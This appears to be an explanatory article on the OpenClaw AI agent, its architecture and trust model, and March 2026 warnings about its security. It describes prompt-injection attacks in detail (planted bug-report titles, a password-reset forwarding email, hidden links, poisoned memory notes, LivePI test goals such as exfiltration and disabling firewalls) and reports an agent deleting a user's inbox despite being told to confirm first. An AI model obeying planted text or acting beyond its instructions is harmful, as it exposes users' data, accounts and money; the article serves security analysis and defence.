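# OpenClaw and the March 2026 warnings that its adoption was outpacing security safeguards

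## OpenClaw and the warnings of March 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. With enough access, it can read and send mail, keep a calendar, run programs and spend money. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. In March 2026, two publications warned that people were adopting it faster than anyone was making it safe. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, covered its adoption by developers and IT workers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, covered its adoption in China in an issue of its weekly newsletter, *US acknowledges AI is accelerating the war with Iran* (2026), whose lead story was on another subject.

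### What the agent does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions with software tools instead of only answering in text. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a software bug. A user who asks a chatbot to fix the bug gets a patch to inspect. An agent reads the code, changes it, tests the change and submits it in the user's name, and the user has few chances to step in before it is done. An agent that misreads a request can therefore do more harm than a chatbot, which would only give a poor answer. It can open files the user never meant to share, use up a paid allowance or permanently delete work.

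OpenClaw runs a continuous process on the user's machine that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. In late January, Fortune (2026) listed calendars, web browsing, online shopping, files, email and messages as its everyday uses. The security firm Snyk, quoted by Krebs on Security, described people building websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and engineers whose agents repaired failing tests and proposed code changes while the engineers were away from their desks. OpenClaw can also start work without a prompt, based on what it has stored about its user. Krebs on Security saw this as the difference between it and established assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

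Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), pointed out that agents have to read files, use credentials and execute commands. Their appeal, he said in a remark quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, "requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the same point in Fortune's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026). He said the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them more interesting and more dangerous. A safeguard that restricts access therefore also removes some of the reason to install the program.

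Users' accounts partly support this. Ma and colleagues collected 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They used a language model to label each post with the human value at stake, such as autonomy or dependability, and whether the user described that value as met. Users described the value as met in 67.7% of posts that reported how well the agent had done its task, but in 10.7% of posts that reported exposure to risk. The second figure is low partly because few people write about a risk to report that all went well, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of all users. But the researchers also sorted the values into six groups, and in every group, most posts about supervising the agent described the value as unmet.

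### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Steinberger had spent 13 years on another company before he built OpenClaw. He has said he built it to help "manage his digital life" and to explore how people and AI might work together. It started as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, later went through the project's version history and extracted every title its front page had carried (Willison, 2026).

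| Date | Name | Description on the front page |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | A command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | A WhatsApp gateway for AI agents; from 19 December, a personal AI assistant |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT, from 10 January Clawdbot | A personal AI assistant |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | A personal AI assistant |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | A personal AI assistant |

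The right-hand column is more revealing because it shows how quickly the project's purpose changed. In 25 days, a utility that sent and answered WhatsApp messages became a personal assistant, with the much wider access an assistant needs. Its security then had to catch up with this new purpose.

The later name changes began when Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger to reconsider "Clawd", a pun on Claude. "Moltbot" came out of a 5 a.m. brainstorm with users and lasted three days because, as he wrote in the post announcing the name OpenClaw, it "never quite rolled off the tongue". In the same post he listed 34 security-related changes to the code, called security the top priority, and reminded users that prompt injection was "still an industry-wide unsolved problem". Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In an email to the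 broadcaster CNBC, quoted by TechTarget, he described OpenClaw as a free hobby project that needed careful configuration and was "not meant for non-technical users". He had therefore conceded a good part of the March warnings before anyone published them.

In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI. He wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and wrote that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 15 February that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support. The OpenClaw Foundation did not introduce itself until the summer, when it announced that it was an American non-profit, that OpenAI was among its major donors, and that it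 had the project's first full-time staff. Steinberger leads a team called Claw Labs inside OpenAI and still makes the project's technical decisions. When the March warnings appeared, he had just changed employers and the project still had no full-time staff.

### The Krebs on Security article

Security specialists had been uneasy about OpenClaw for weeks. On 12 February Goldman reported that Shea-Blymyer and Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, were worried about misconfigured permissions, leaks and hijacking. Both took some comfort in who was using it. Seri expected companies to be much slower than hobbyists to adopt such an uncontrolled system, and Shea-Blymyer thought it was good that hobbyists were going first, because everyone would learn a lot "before anybody tries it at an enterprise level".

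Less than four weeks later, on 8 March, Krebs on Security published *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts*. The article opens by describing the growing popularity of agents among developers and IT workers, who often have privileged access to their employers' systems. Its main argument is that agents blur the boundaries between data and code, between trusted co-worker and insider threat, and between expert and novice hacker.

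Ordinary software keeps data separate from instructions, but a language model takes in both as text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can end up working as a command. Krebs on Security's main example concerns Cline, an AI coding assistant. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report, and an automated AI workflow at Cline acted on it. After several more exploits, thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw that their owners had not asked for. Because the injected text manipulated Cline's workflow and not OpenClaw, the incident is evidence about agents in general more than about OpenClaw's own defences.

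The article cites Willison on the danger to a user's data. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta" because an attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out. An OpenClaw installation that reads its owner's mail, browses the web and sends messages has all three by design. James Wilson, enterprise technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, added that far too many people installed it on personal machines with no isolation. He would not use such an agent without a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one), a separate network and strict firewall rules.

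An insider threat is harm done through access that an organisation has itself granted, whether by malice, by mistake or after a takeover. In an example of a mistake from Krebs on Security, OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to confirm before acting. O'Reilly described how a takeover could happen. He found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet and warned that an outsider who reached a misconfigured one could read every credential the agent used, pose as its owner and alter what the owner saw. Researchers at Orca Security described a similar risk inside company networks. An intruder who has broken into one machine normally has to work to reach the next, but might instead plant text where a trusted agent will read it and use the agent's access to go further. This was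 a forecast, and Krebs on Security cited no breach of this kind. Scientific American advised readers to treat OpenClaw like a new hire, with minimum permissions and close supervision.

The boundary between expert and novice concerns what AI lets unskilled people do and has little to do with OpenClaw's safeguards. The article's positive example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Matt Schlicht had an OpenClaw agent build it without writing any code himself, and it had more than 1.5 million registered agents in under a week. The security firm Wiz then found that a key left in the site's public code gave access to its database, which showed that those agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

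The criminal example comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. These devices guard the edge of an organisation's network and let staff log in from outside. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in them. The attacker scanned the internet for management pages that owners had left open, tried commonly reused passwords, and got in where the device required only a password. The attacker then extracted each device's configuration file, which contained recoverable passwords for remote access and a map of the network behind it, and used scripts written with AI help to decrypt and sort these files. With the stolen passwords, the attacker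 entered internal networks, copied complete databases of account credentials from several organisations, and targeted backup servers, a common step before ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. The attacker used one to write tools and draw up attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates, and turned to another for more help when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker submitted a victim's entire internal network layout, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems.

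AWS could see all this because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. These files also show that the attacker could not compile custom exploits or repair failed ones, repeatedly recorded failures against patched services and closed ports, and moved on to easier targets. AWS put the attacker's own skill at low to medium. AI had let the attacker operate as widely as a larger team, but not carry out attacks that required expert skill. AWS's judgement that such a campaign would once have needed a bigger and more skilled group is an informed estimate, not based on a comparison with an earlier campaign. It recommended long-established defences, chiefly taking management pages off the internet and requiring a second proof of identity at login. AWS's account does not mention OpenClaw.

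Most of the people whom Krebs on Security quoted sell security. O'Reilly founded the testing firm DVULN, and Snyk, Orca, Rapid7 and grith.ai, the source for the Cline story, are also security firms. Wilson and Willison are the main exceptions. Security vendors benefit when people are alarmed, but they also examine such systems for a living, and others can check much of what they reported, such as an open control panel and a planted bug report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenClaw also appointed O'Reilly its security representative to harden the project from within, and he remained cautious about the software. The article is good evidence that particular failures occurred or were possible, but it includes no count of OpenClaw's users and no measure of how fast its defences were improving.

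### The ASPI newsletter

ASPI's Cyber & Tech Digest for 7 to 13 March said that OpenClaw adoption "races ahead of security guardrails in China". The item separates facts from commentary. The factual part summarises reports by Reuters, Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post, MIT Technology Review and The Information that local governments offered subsidies for projects built on OpenClaw while central agencies issued warnings and restricted it in state bodies. ASPI says that it uses AI tools to help with research and drafting, and that its staff write the commentary themselves.

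In the commentary, Fergus Ryan argued that security warnings had "barely kept pace" with the frenzy over OpenClaw, and that Beijing's restrictions applied only to state agencies, banks and the military. He said millions of ordinary users and private firms were running the tool with no enforceable guardrails.

The factual part gives no evidence for the "millions". Its only attendance or user figure is the nearly one thousand people who came to a free installation event in Shenzhen. One of the people quoted, Anna Wu of the investment firm Van Eck, had told Bloomberg that talk of one-person companies reshaping the workforce was premature without stronger usage data. The headline about a race is therefore based on Ryan's reading of a week's press. His observation about who fell outside the restrictions is better supported, because it follows from the list of bodies named in the press reports.

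### What counts as a safeguard

Krebs on Security and ASPI often meant different things by "safeguards". A safeguard can be a disposition trained into the language model, such as a tendency to ignore commands buried in a web page. It can also be a limit that software enforces whatever the model outputs, such as a password on the control panel, a virtual machine or a block on deleting mail. A third kind is a rule imposed by an organisation or a state, such as an employer's ban on using the program on office computers. Wilson complained about missing software limits, while Ryan complained about missing rules. When Krebs on Security described prompt injection as tricking a system into disregarding its own safeguards, it was referring largely to the trained kind.

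Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was only part of the model's input, so whether the model followed it depended on its training. Software that blocked each deletion until she clicked to approve it would have protected her inbox even when the model failed to follow the instruction.

The strongest form of the March 2026 claim is that use of OpenClaw grew faster than safeguards in the models, in the software, and in the rules of organisations and states. Neither publication put it quite that way. Krebs on Security ended with O'Reilly's open question of whether defenders could adapt "fast enough to survive", and Ryan wrote only about China. The strong claim would be false if even one of the three kinds of safeguard kept up, which is a real possibility because they develop at different speeds. A programmer can fix a hole in the code within hours, though the fix protects only those who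 install it, and a ministry can ban the program from its offices overnight. But Steinberger had told his users in January that nobody in the industry had a fix for models following instructions planted in text.

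## How OpenClaw turns a message into an action

Suppose someone sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to move their Thursday meeting and tell the others. OpenClaw adds background information to the message and sends both to a language model. OpenClaw then runs the tool the model selects, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job is done. In the simplest case, the sender is the operator, the person who owns the installation and on whose authority it acts. But other people can influence almost every step.

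### Receiving the message

The message goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's continuously running process. According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the gateway works with more than twenty chat services, including workplace systems such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect to the gateway itself, though some operators have opened theirs to the internet.

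Each chat service has an adapter that converts its messages into a common format. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists the contents as the sender, the text, any attachments and channel details. OpenClaw transcribes voice notes at this stage. The gateway then assigns the message to a session, an ongoing conversation with its own history. It handles each session's messages one at a time because simultaneous requests could interfere with each other.

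The gateway also checks who sent the message. According to OpenClaw's security documentation as of May 2026, direct messages use "pairing" by default. A stranger who writes to the agent receives a short code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the code. Operators can instead list permitted senders or let anyone write. In group chats, they can restrict the agent to certain groups and people, and have it respond only when mentioned.

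People the operator has approved can give the agent orders, but others can still supply text to the model because OpenClaw by default passes on quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread, whoever wrote them. For example, if the operator replies to a colleague's message in a group chat and asks the agent to move the meeting, the model may also receive the colleague's words.

### Assembling the context

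A language model works only from its training and the text that the gateway supplies with each call, known as its context. It can use yesterday's conversation or the operator's calendar only if that text includes them. OpenClaw's *System prompt* (May 2026 version) explains how the gateway builds the context. The context begins with OpenClaw's instructions, including one to act on requests that can be acted on, continue until the work is done or blocked, and verify the result. A short safety passage discourages seeking power or bypassing oversight. OpenClaw calls this passage "advisory" and recommends software limits to operators who want a rule enforced.

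The gateway next adds files from the agent's workspace, a folder on the operator's computer. OpenClaw gives most of them a distinct purpose.

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Persona, boundaries and tone | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and character | Every turn |
| USER.md | A profile of the user | Every turn |
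| TOOLS.md | The user's notes on tools | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | A long-term summary | Every turn, if the file exists |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for periodic checks | When periodic checks are on |
| Daily notes | Detailed records | Usually only when the model looks them up |

In the May version, the gateway passes the model at most 12,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 in total. The full files stay on disk, but part of a long file may not reach the model unless the model opens that file.

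The context also includes a list of skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. To save space, the gateway supplies only each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full instructions when it needs them. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public repository, so strangers may have written them. Finally, the gateway adds the agent's available tools and the chat history. OpenClaw summarises conversations that have grown too long, so the model may no longer receive an early instruction if the summary left it out.

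For the meeting request, the context might include a note that the operator prefers mornings and the description of a calendar skill. OpenClaw's instructions include the time zone but not the current time, which keeps them the same from one turn to the next and cheaper to process. The model can get the current time from a status tool to work out which Thursday the operator means.

### Running the tools

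The gateway then sends the context to a model, which may run on the operator's own hardware or on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When OpenClaw is described as a program that runs on the user's computer, this refers to the gateway and its files, not necessarily the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the context leaves the computer, including any private notes in it.

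The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the gateway runs the requested tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. For the Thursday meeting, the model might open the calendar skill, run a command that lists the day's events, and receive a title, a time and the guests' names. It might then run another command to move the event, and use a messaging tool to write to each guest. The model picks each step after receiving the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence programmed in advance.

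Before running a tool, OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form. This check can catch a missing date but not a wrong one. If the operator has two meetings on Thursday, a request to move either one passes, so any clarifying question has to come from the model. If the model has produced no answer after the tools finish, OpenClaw can call it once more without tools. If a tool failed and no retry succeeded, that last call includes an instruction to report the failure and not to claim success. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a default time limit of 48 hours for a single run.

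Tool output is the broadest route for outside material to reach the agent. OpenClaw's May security documentation lists web pages, search results, emails, documents and attachments as untrusted content that the agent may read, even when only the operator can message it. A meeting invitation is also untrusted, because its sender wrote the description. Once the calendar tool returns that description, it is in the same context as the operator's request, and the model might follow an instruction planted in it. OpenClaw marks external text as untrusted, but the markers help only if the model takes them into account.

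*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) locates the risks in OpenClaw's message entry points, routing, tools and local storage, as well as in the model's responses. An evaluation that only graded the model's answers to questions would miss most of these risks.

### Starting work without a message

For much of 2026, OpenClaw started work unprompted mainly through the heartbeat, a periodic call to the model. In July, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the gateway made this call every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The standard message was an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and leave old tasks from earlier chats alone. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply "HEARTBEAT_OK", which the gateway normally discarded.

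The project's example checklist includes a quick scan for anything urgent in the inbox. If the checklist file was blank, the gateway skipped the model call to save money. If the file was missing, the call went ahead and the model decided what to do. By default, the July version did not send the outcome to any chat app, so the agent could use its tools without notifying the operator.

By November the project had replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle, and sends its results to the owner's direct messages. The operator can edit or delete the job, and OpenClaw does not recreate it after deletion. The timing has hardly changed, but the operator is now more likely to find out what a check did.

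The agent can also create scheduled jobs, which keep running after the conversation that prompted them ends. After moving the meeting, it could schedule a check for Wednesday evening to see whether everyone had confirmed. A job prompted by a planted instruction would also keep running. OpenClaw's May documentation recommends turning off the scheduling tool and several others for any agent that handles untrusted content, which includes any assistant that reads its owner's mail. An operator who followed this advice would lose the agent's ability to schedule its own follow-ups, which is one reason to have such an assistant.

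Other services can start a run through a webhook, a web address where one program notifies another that something has happened. The notification may include text written by a stranger, such as a new email. OpenClaw advises operators to distrust its contents even when it comes from a system they control.

### Files that the agent can rewrite

An agent carries information between sessions in its persistent state, the files (memory, identity, skills and settings) that it keeps and rereads. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026) describes the memory as plain text files and a local database. The database stores notes as passages indexed by meaning, so the agent can find a relevant note even when its wording differs from the search.

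*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out that because the agent's memory is plain text, an administrator can read all of it without special software. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a system with no compilation step, "just markdown files that shape behavior" (Markdown is a simple format for text with headings and lists). Anyone who can edit those files can just as easily change how the agent behaves.

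The agent needs to edit these files to remember anything new, so what it writes can direct its later work. If the operator mentions never wanting meetings on Fridays, the agent can save this and avoid Friday the next time it moves an appointment. In the July version, operators could also ask the agent in an ordinary chat to rewrite HEARTBEAT.md, or give it standing permission to improve the checklist when it went out of date.

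The same arrangement can hide where a sentence came from. OpenClaw labels the text of a web page as external when it first reaches the model. If the model then writes a note about the page in MEMORY.md, the note appears in later runs under the heading "Project Context", next to the operator's instructions. A false statement in a meeting invitation could affect the agent long after the meeting. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists this persistence of information and influence across interactions among the features that underlie OpenClaw's later security and privacy risks.

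OpenClaw protects some settings from the agent. As of May, the tool for changing the gateway's configuration blocked changes to the rules on approving commands. It let the agent adjust only a few settings, such as the choice of model and whether to wait for a mention in a group chat. But the restriction applied only to that tool, so an agent with permission to run any command on the computer could ordinarily edit the settings file directly.

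### One trust boundary per gateway

The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports "one trust boundary per gateway". The boundary can contain either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. The May wording was narrower, with one *trusted operator* boundary per gateway, modeled on a personal assistant with a single user.

OpenClaw does not protect mutually hostile users of the same gateway from each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the operator gave it. Separate sessions can keep conversations apart, but they do not give people separate permissions. If the operator approves a colleague to arrange meetings through the agent, that colleague could also ask it for a private file. If the agent's tools can open the file, the gateway has no rule that reserves it for the operator. In May OpenClaw called it a "real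 risk" to let everyone in a Slack workspace message the agent. In September, OpenClaw's *Release notes* warned that, unless the operator restricted them, agents with the relevant tools could now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. OpenClaw tells people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate computers.

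The September trust model also lets the agent run commands on the host (the computer running the gateway) without asking for approval. OpenClaw describes this default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". A sandbox that limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach is available, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that it is off by default.

These defaults affect what the project counts as a flaw. OpenClaw normally closes a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. Its published flaws therefore leave out many attacks in which injected text causes the model to misuse permissions it already has. A drop in published flaws would not show that such attacks had become rarer.

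The documented default was once stricter. A code change headed *fix* had limited commands on the host to an allowlist of permitted programs and made the agent ask before running anything else. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, an advisory from around late February on a flaw in the Mac version, described blocking commands as the default there. In early April, less than four weeks after the Krebs on Security article, the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.4.2* announced a switch to "YOLO mode", in which commands on the host run without a prompt. On this point, the project chose convenience over a documented safeguard after the March warnings, though it is hard to judge how much the change meant for a typical user because the earlier settings depended on where a command ran.

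OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to rely on the model last. It tells them to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage that would follow. The default settings follow only part of this advice. Pairing restricts who may send messages, but by default there is no sandbox and there are no approval prompts, so little restricts what the model can do once a message gets through. According to OpenClaw, the agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use the network and, if it has access to a chat account, message anyone.

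In the Thursday meeting example, the operator relies on the model to pick the right event and people, treat the invitation's text as information rather than instructions, write only accurate notes to memory, and report honestly if something goes wrong. OpenClaw gives the model written guidance on several of these points, but by default no software check prevents it from getting them wrong.

### The case for the defaults and the case against

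The project's defence begins with the user's ownership of the computer. *Governance Architecture* quotes the project's stated design goal as keeping AI capabilities "within governable physical boundaries", which here means on a computer that the user controls. Owners can already run any command on their own machines, so an agent that runs commands for them gains no power that they lack. The memory stays on the owner's disk in a form they can read, and nobody else needs access to the gateway.

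Approval prompts would also make the agent less useful. Moving one meeting may take several commands, and an operator who had to approve each one could just as easily move the meeting themselves. Nobody would be available to approve commands during a check at three in the morning. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of July, commands that need approval are blocked by default when no approval screen is available, so a strict setting could stop much unattended work. Operators who want tighter control can permit only certain commands, have the agent ask about the rest, or block commands altogether. OpenClaw also publishes a restrictive configuration to copy and a program that checks an installation for risky settings. It calls itself both a product and an experiment and admits that no setup is perfectly secure.

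Critics object that many users are not the kind of operator the project is meant for. James Wilson made this complaint in the Krebs on Security article, and Steinberger's own warning to non-technical users suggests the same concern. *ASTELD* (2026), which analyses the March version, finds a difficulty in the basic design, which takes commands through channels built for people to talk to each other, not for controlling machines. Chat apps make it easy for others to contact the user, add them to groups and forward them text, and an operator has to treat each of these as a possible route to the computer.

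OpenClaw advises companies that a team sharing an agent should run it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or similar isolated system, with its own browser and accounts, and should not sign it in to anyone's personal accounts. Someone who installs OpenClaw on the family laptop, already signed in to email and a password manager, has taken none of these precautions. Wilson gave no figure for how many people are in that position, so "many" reflects his experience rather than a count.

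The trust model also has a weakness even when users are careful. The model covers who may use the gateway, but much of the text the agent reads comes from people who never use it. An operator who lives alone, owns the computer and approves no other senders meets all of the model's conditions, but the agent still reads invitations written by strangers. OpenClaw acknowledges this in its documentation. Trusting the operator can therefore justify giving the agent broad permissions, but it cannot make the text the agent reads safe.

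An operator can approve an agent's work without seeing all the text the agent will read. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026), describes a security test of a product other than OpenClaw, a commercial assistant that fixed software bugs when a developer tagged a bug report. Its makers reasoned that anyone who tagged a report had consented to everything the assistant then did. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible text. The developer saw an ordinary bug report and tagged it, but the assistant processed the raw text, including the hidden instructions.

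## How text the agent reads can become a command

The instructions that IBM's testers hid in a bug report could work because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. OpenClaw labels outside material, and developers train models to heed such labels, but nothing inside the model forces it to keep orders separate from information.

### Data and instructions in one sequence

Databases once had a similar weakness. To look up a customer, an online shop sends its database a command containing the name the customer typed. If the shop's software pastes the name straight into the command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. They solved it with parameterised queries, in which the software sends the command with a gap for the name, which it sends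 separately. The database then treats the visitor's entry only as a name.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both arise from mixing trusted and untrusted material. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. A model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. Although the recruiter supplied the CV as data, the model processes the hidden instruction as tokens, just as it does the recruiter's request.

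Developers can make a model treat instructions and data differently to some extent. They can mark a passage as data, and they can train the model to rank the operator's instructions above any that appear in an email. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction that is not built into the technology. Training makes the model more likely to follow the operator, but an attacker can search for wording that defeats this tendency.

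He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting the damage when the trick works. Specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Writing in December 2025, three months before the March warnings about OpenClaw, he feared that the same thing would happen with generative AI.

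David C's argument explains why nobody can promise that a model will resist every injection, but measuring how often injections succeed takes experiments.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the person writing to the model tries to override instructions that rank higher, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, someone who may have no access to the system writes text that the system will later process. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) name emails, documents and code repositories as typical carriers. Indirect injection matters more for a person who runs OpenClaw alone, since they have little reason to attack their own agent.

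Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and not their own problem.

Indirect injection also seems harder to resist. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two sets of attacks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But a gap is plausible, because an agent is often supposed to act on what it reads. An agent asked to work through a to-do list, for example, has to follow the operator's items and ignore one that an attacker added.

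### One email and the lethal trifecta

Willison illustrates the danger with an email addressed to a user's assistant. The sender claims the user wants the assistant to forward all password-reset emails to a certain address and then delete them from the inbox.

Suppose OpenClaw finds this email when it checks the inbox in the morning. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as a request, it searches the inbox for password-reset emails, sends them to the address and deletes the originals. Many reset emails contain a link that lets anyone who has it choose a new password. The attacker can ask a shop or a bank for a reset, wait for the agent to forward the link, and take over the account. Pairing does not help, because the stranger never messages the agent through a chat app. Each tool request also passes OpenClaw's format check.

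The theft requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta: the stranger's email is the untrusted content, the reset emails are the private data, and the ability to send mail is the outside communication. Removing any one of them stops this theft, though some are much harder to give up than others.

An operator could keep private data from the agent by giving it a new mailbox and a computer with nothing personal on it. The stranger can still write to that mailbox, and the model may comply, but it will find no password reset emails to forward. The agent also can no longer sort its owner's mail or plan around their calendar, so it becomes closer to a research assistant. It could still send spam or spend any money it controls.

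Blocking all untrusted content gives the strongest protection, since no attacker's text reaches the model. But it also cuts the agent off from email, web pages, search results and most shared documents, leaving it to work on its owner's own files. An operator could try to let in only messages from trusted people, but those people forward things that strangers wrote, and attackers sometimes take over their accounts.

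Someone who mainly wants summaries loses less by blocking the agent's outside communication. The agent could read everything and draft replies, and the owner would send them. Willison writes that vendors usually fix reported cases by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. Closing every route is difficult because an agent can send data out by requesting a web address that contains it, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A strict block therefore also stops ordinary browsing, bookings, purchases and messages to other people.

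The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but other attacks don't require all three. An agent that cannot send anything can still delete files, give its owner a false summary or save a planted instruction to memory if it reads untrusted content and has one suitable tool. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three conditions, but an OpenClaw user who wants an assistant that answers mail would have to give up the main reason to install it.

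### Many chances to fail

A person who pastes a web page into a chatbot exposes the model once to any hostile text on that page, then reads the answer. OpenClaw can read new mail every half hour during its periodic checks, even while its owner is asleep. Over months, even a model that rarely follows planted instructions may read enough of them to follow one.

If *p* is the chance that one hostile item succeeds, the chance that the agent resists *n* items in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 items succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% for 100 items but is about 63% for 1,000.

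This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so resisting one hostile email does not change the agent's chance of resisting the next. Real attempts are not independent. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attacker tried repeatedly to hijack the model while it operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have had a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts and would almost certainly have succeeded within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

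Failures cluster because only some tricks work on a given model. Suppose a model always follows 1% of possible tricks and never follows the rest. An attacker who sends it the same randomly chosen trick 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different random tricks has about a 63% chance. The formula therefore exaggerates the danger from one email sent repeatedly. It can also understate the danger from an attacker who studies each failure and changes the wording. The number of hostile items a typical OpenClaw user receives is unknown too, so the 63% figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast.

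### Attacks on live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested these attacks in conditions close to everyday use. They installed a March version of OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small amount of real money. They filled a folder with the finances, travel plans and work notes of a fictional user. The attacker wanted the agent to do one of five things: email out files about the wallet, switch off the server's firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, send an outsider a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency.

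The 169 cases combined these goals with different carriers and disguises. Some presented the harmful step as the last item of an ordinary checklist, and others invented a record of earlier approvals. In the email cases, the user asked the agent to check the five latest messages, one of which came from the attacker, and reply. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was reached. A language model judged each case, and the researchers checked for traces where an attack should have left them, such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting.

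| Model | Email (50 cases) | Local document (50) | Online tutorial (50) | Code repository (4) | Group chat (15) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 27.8% |
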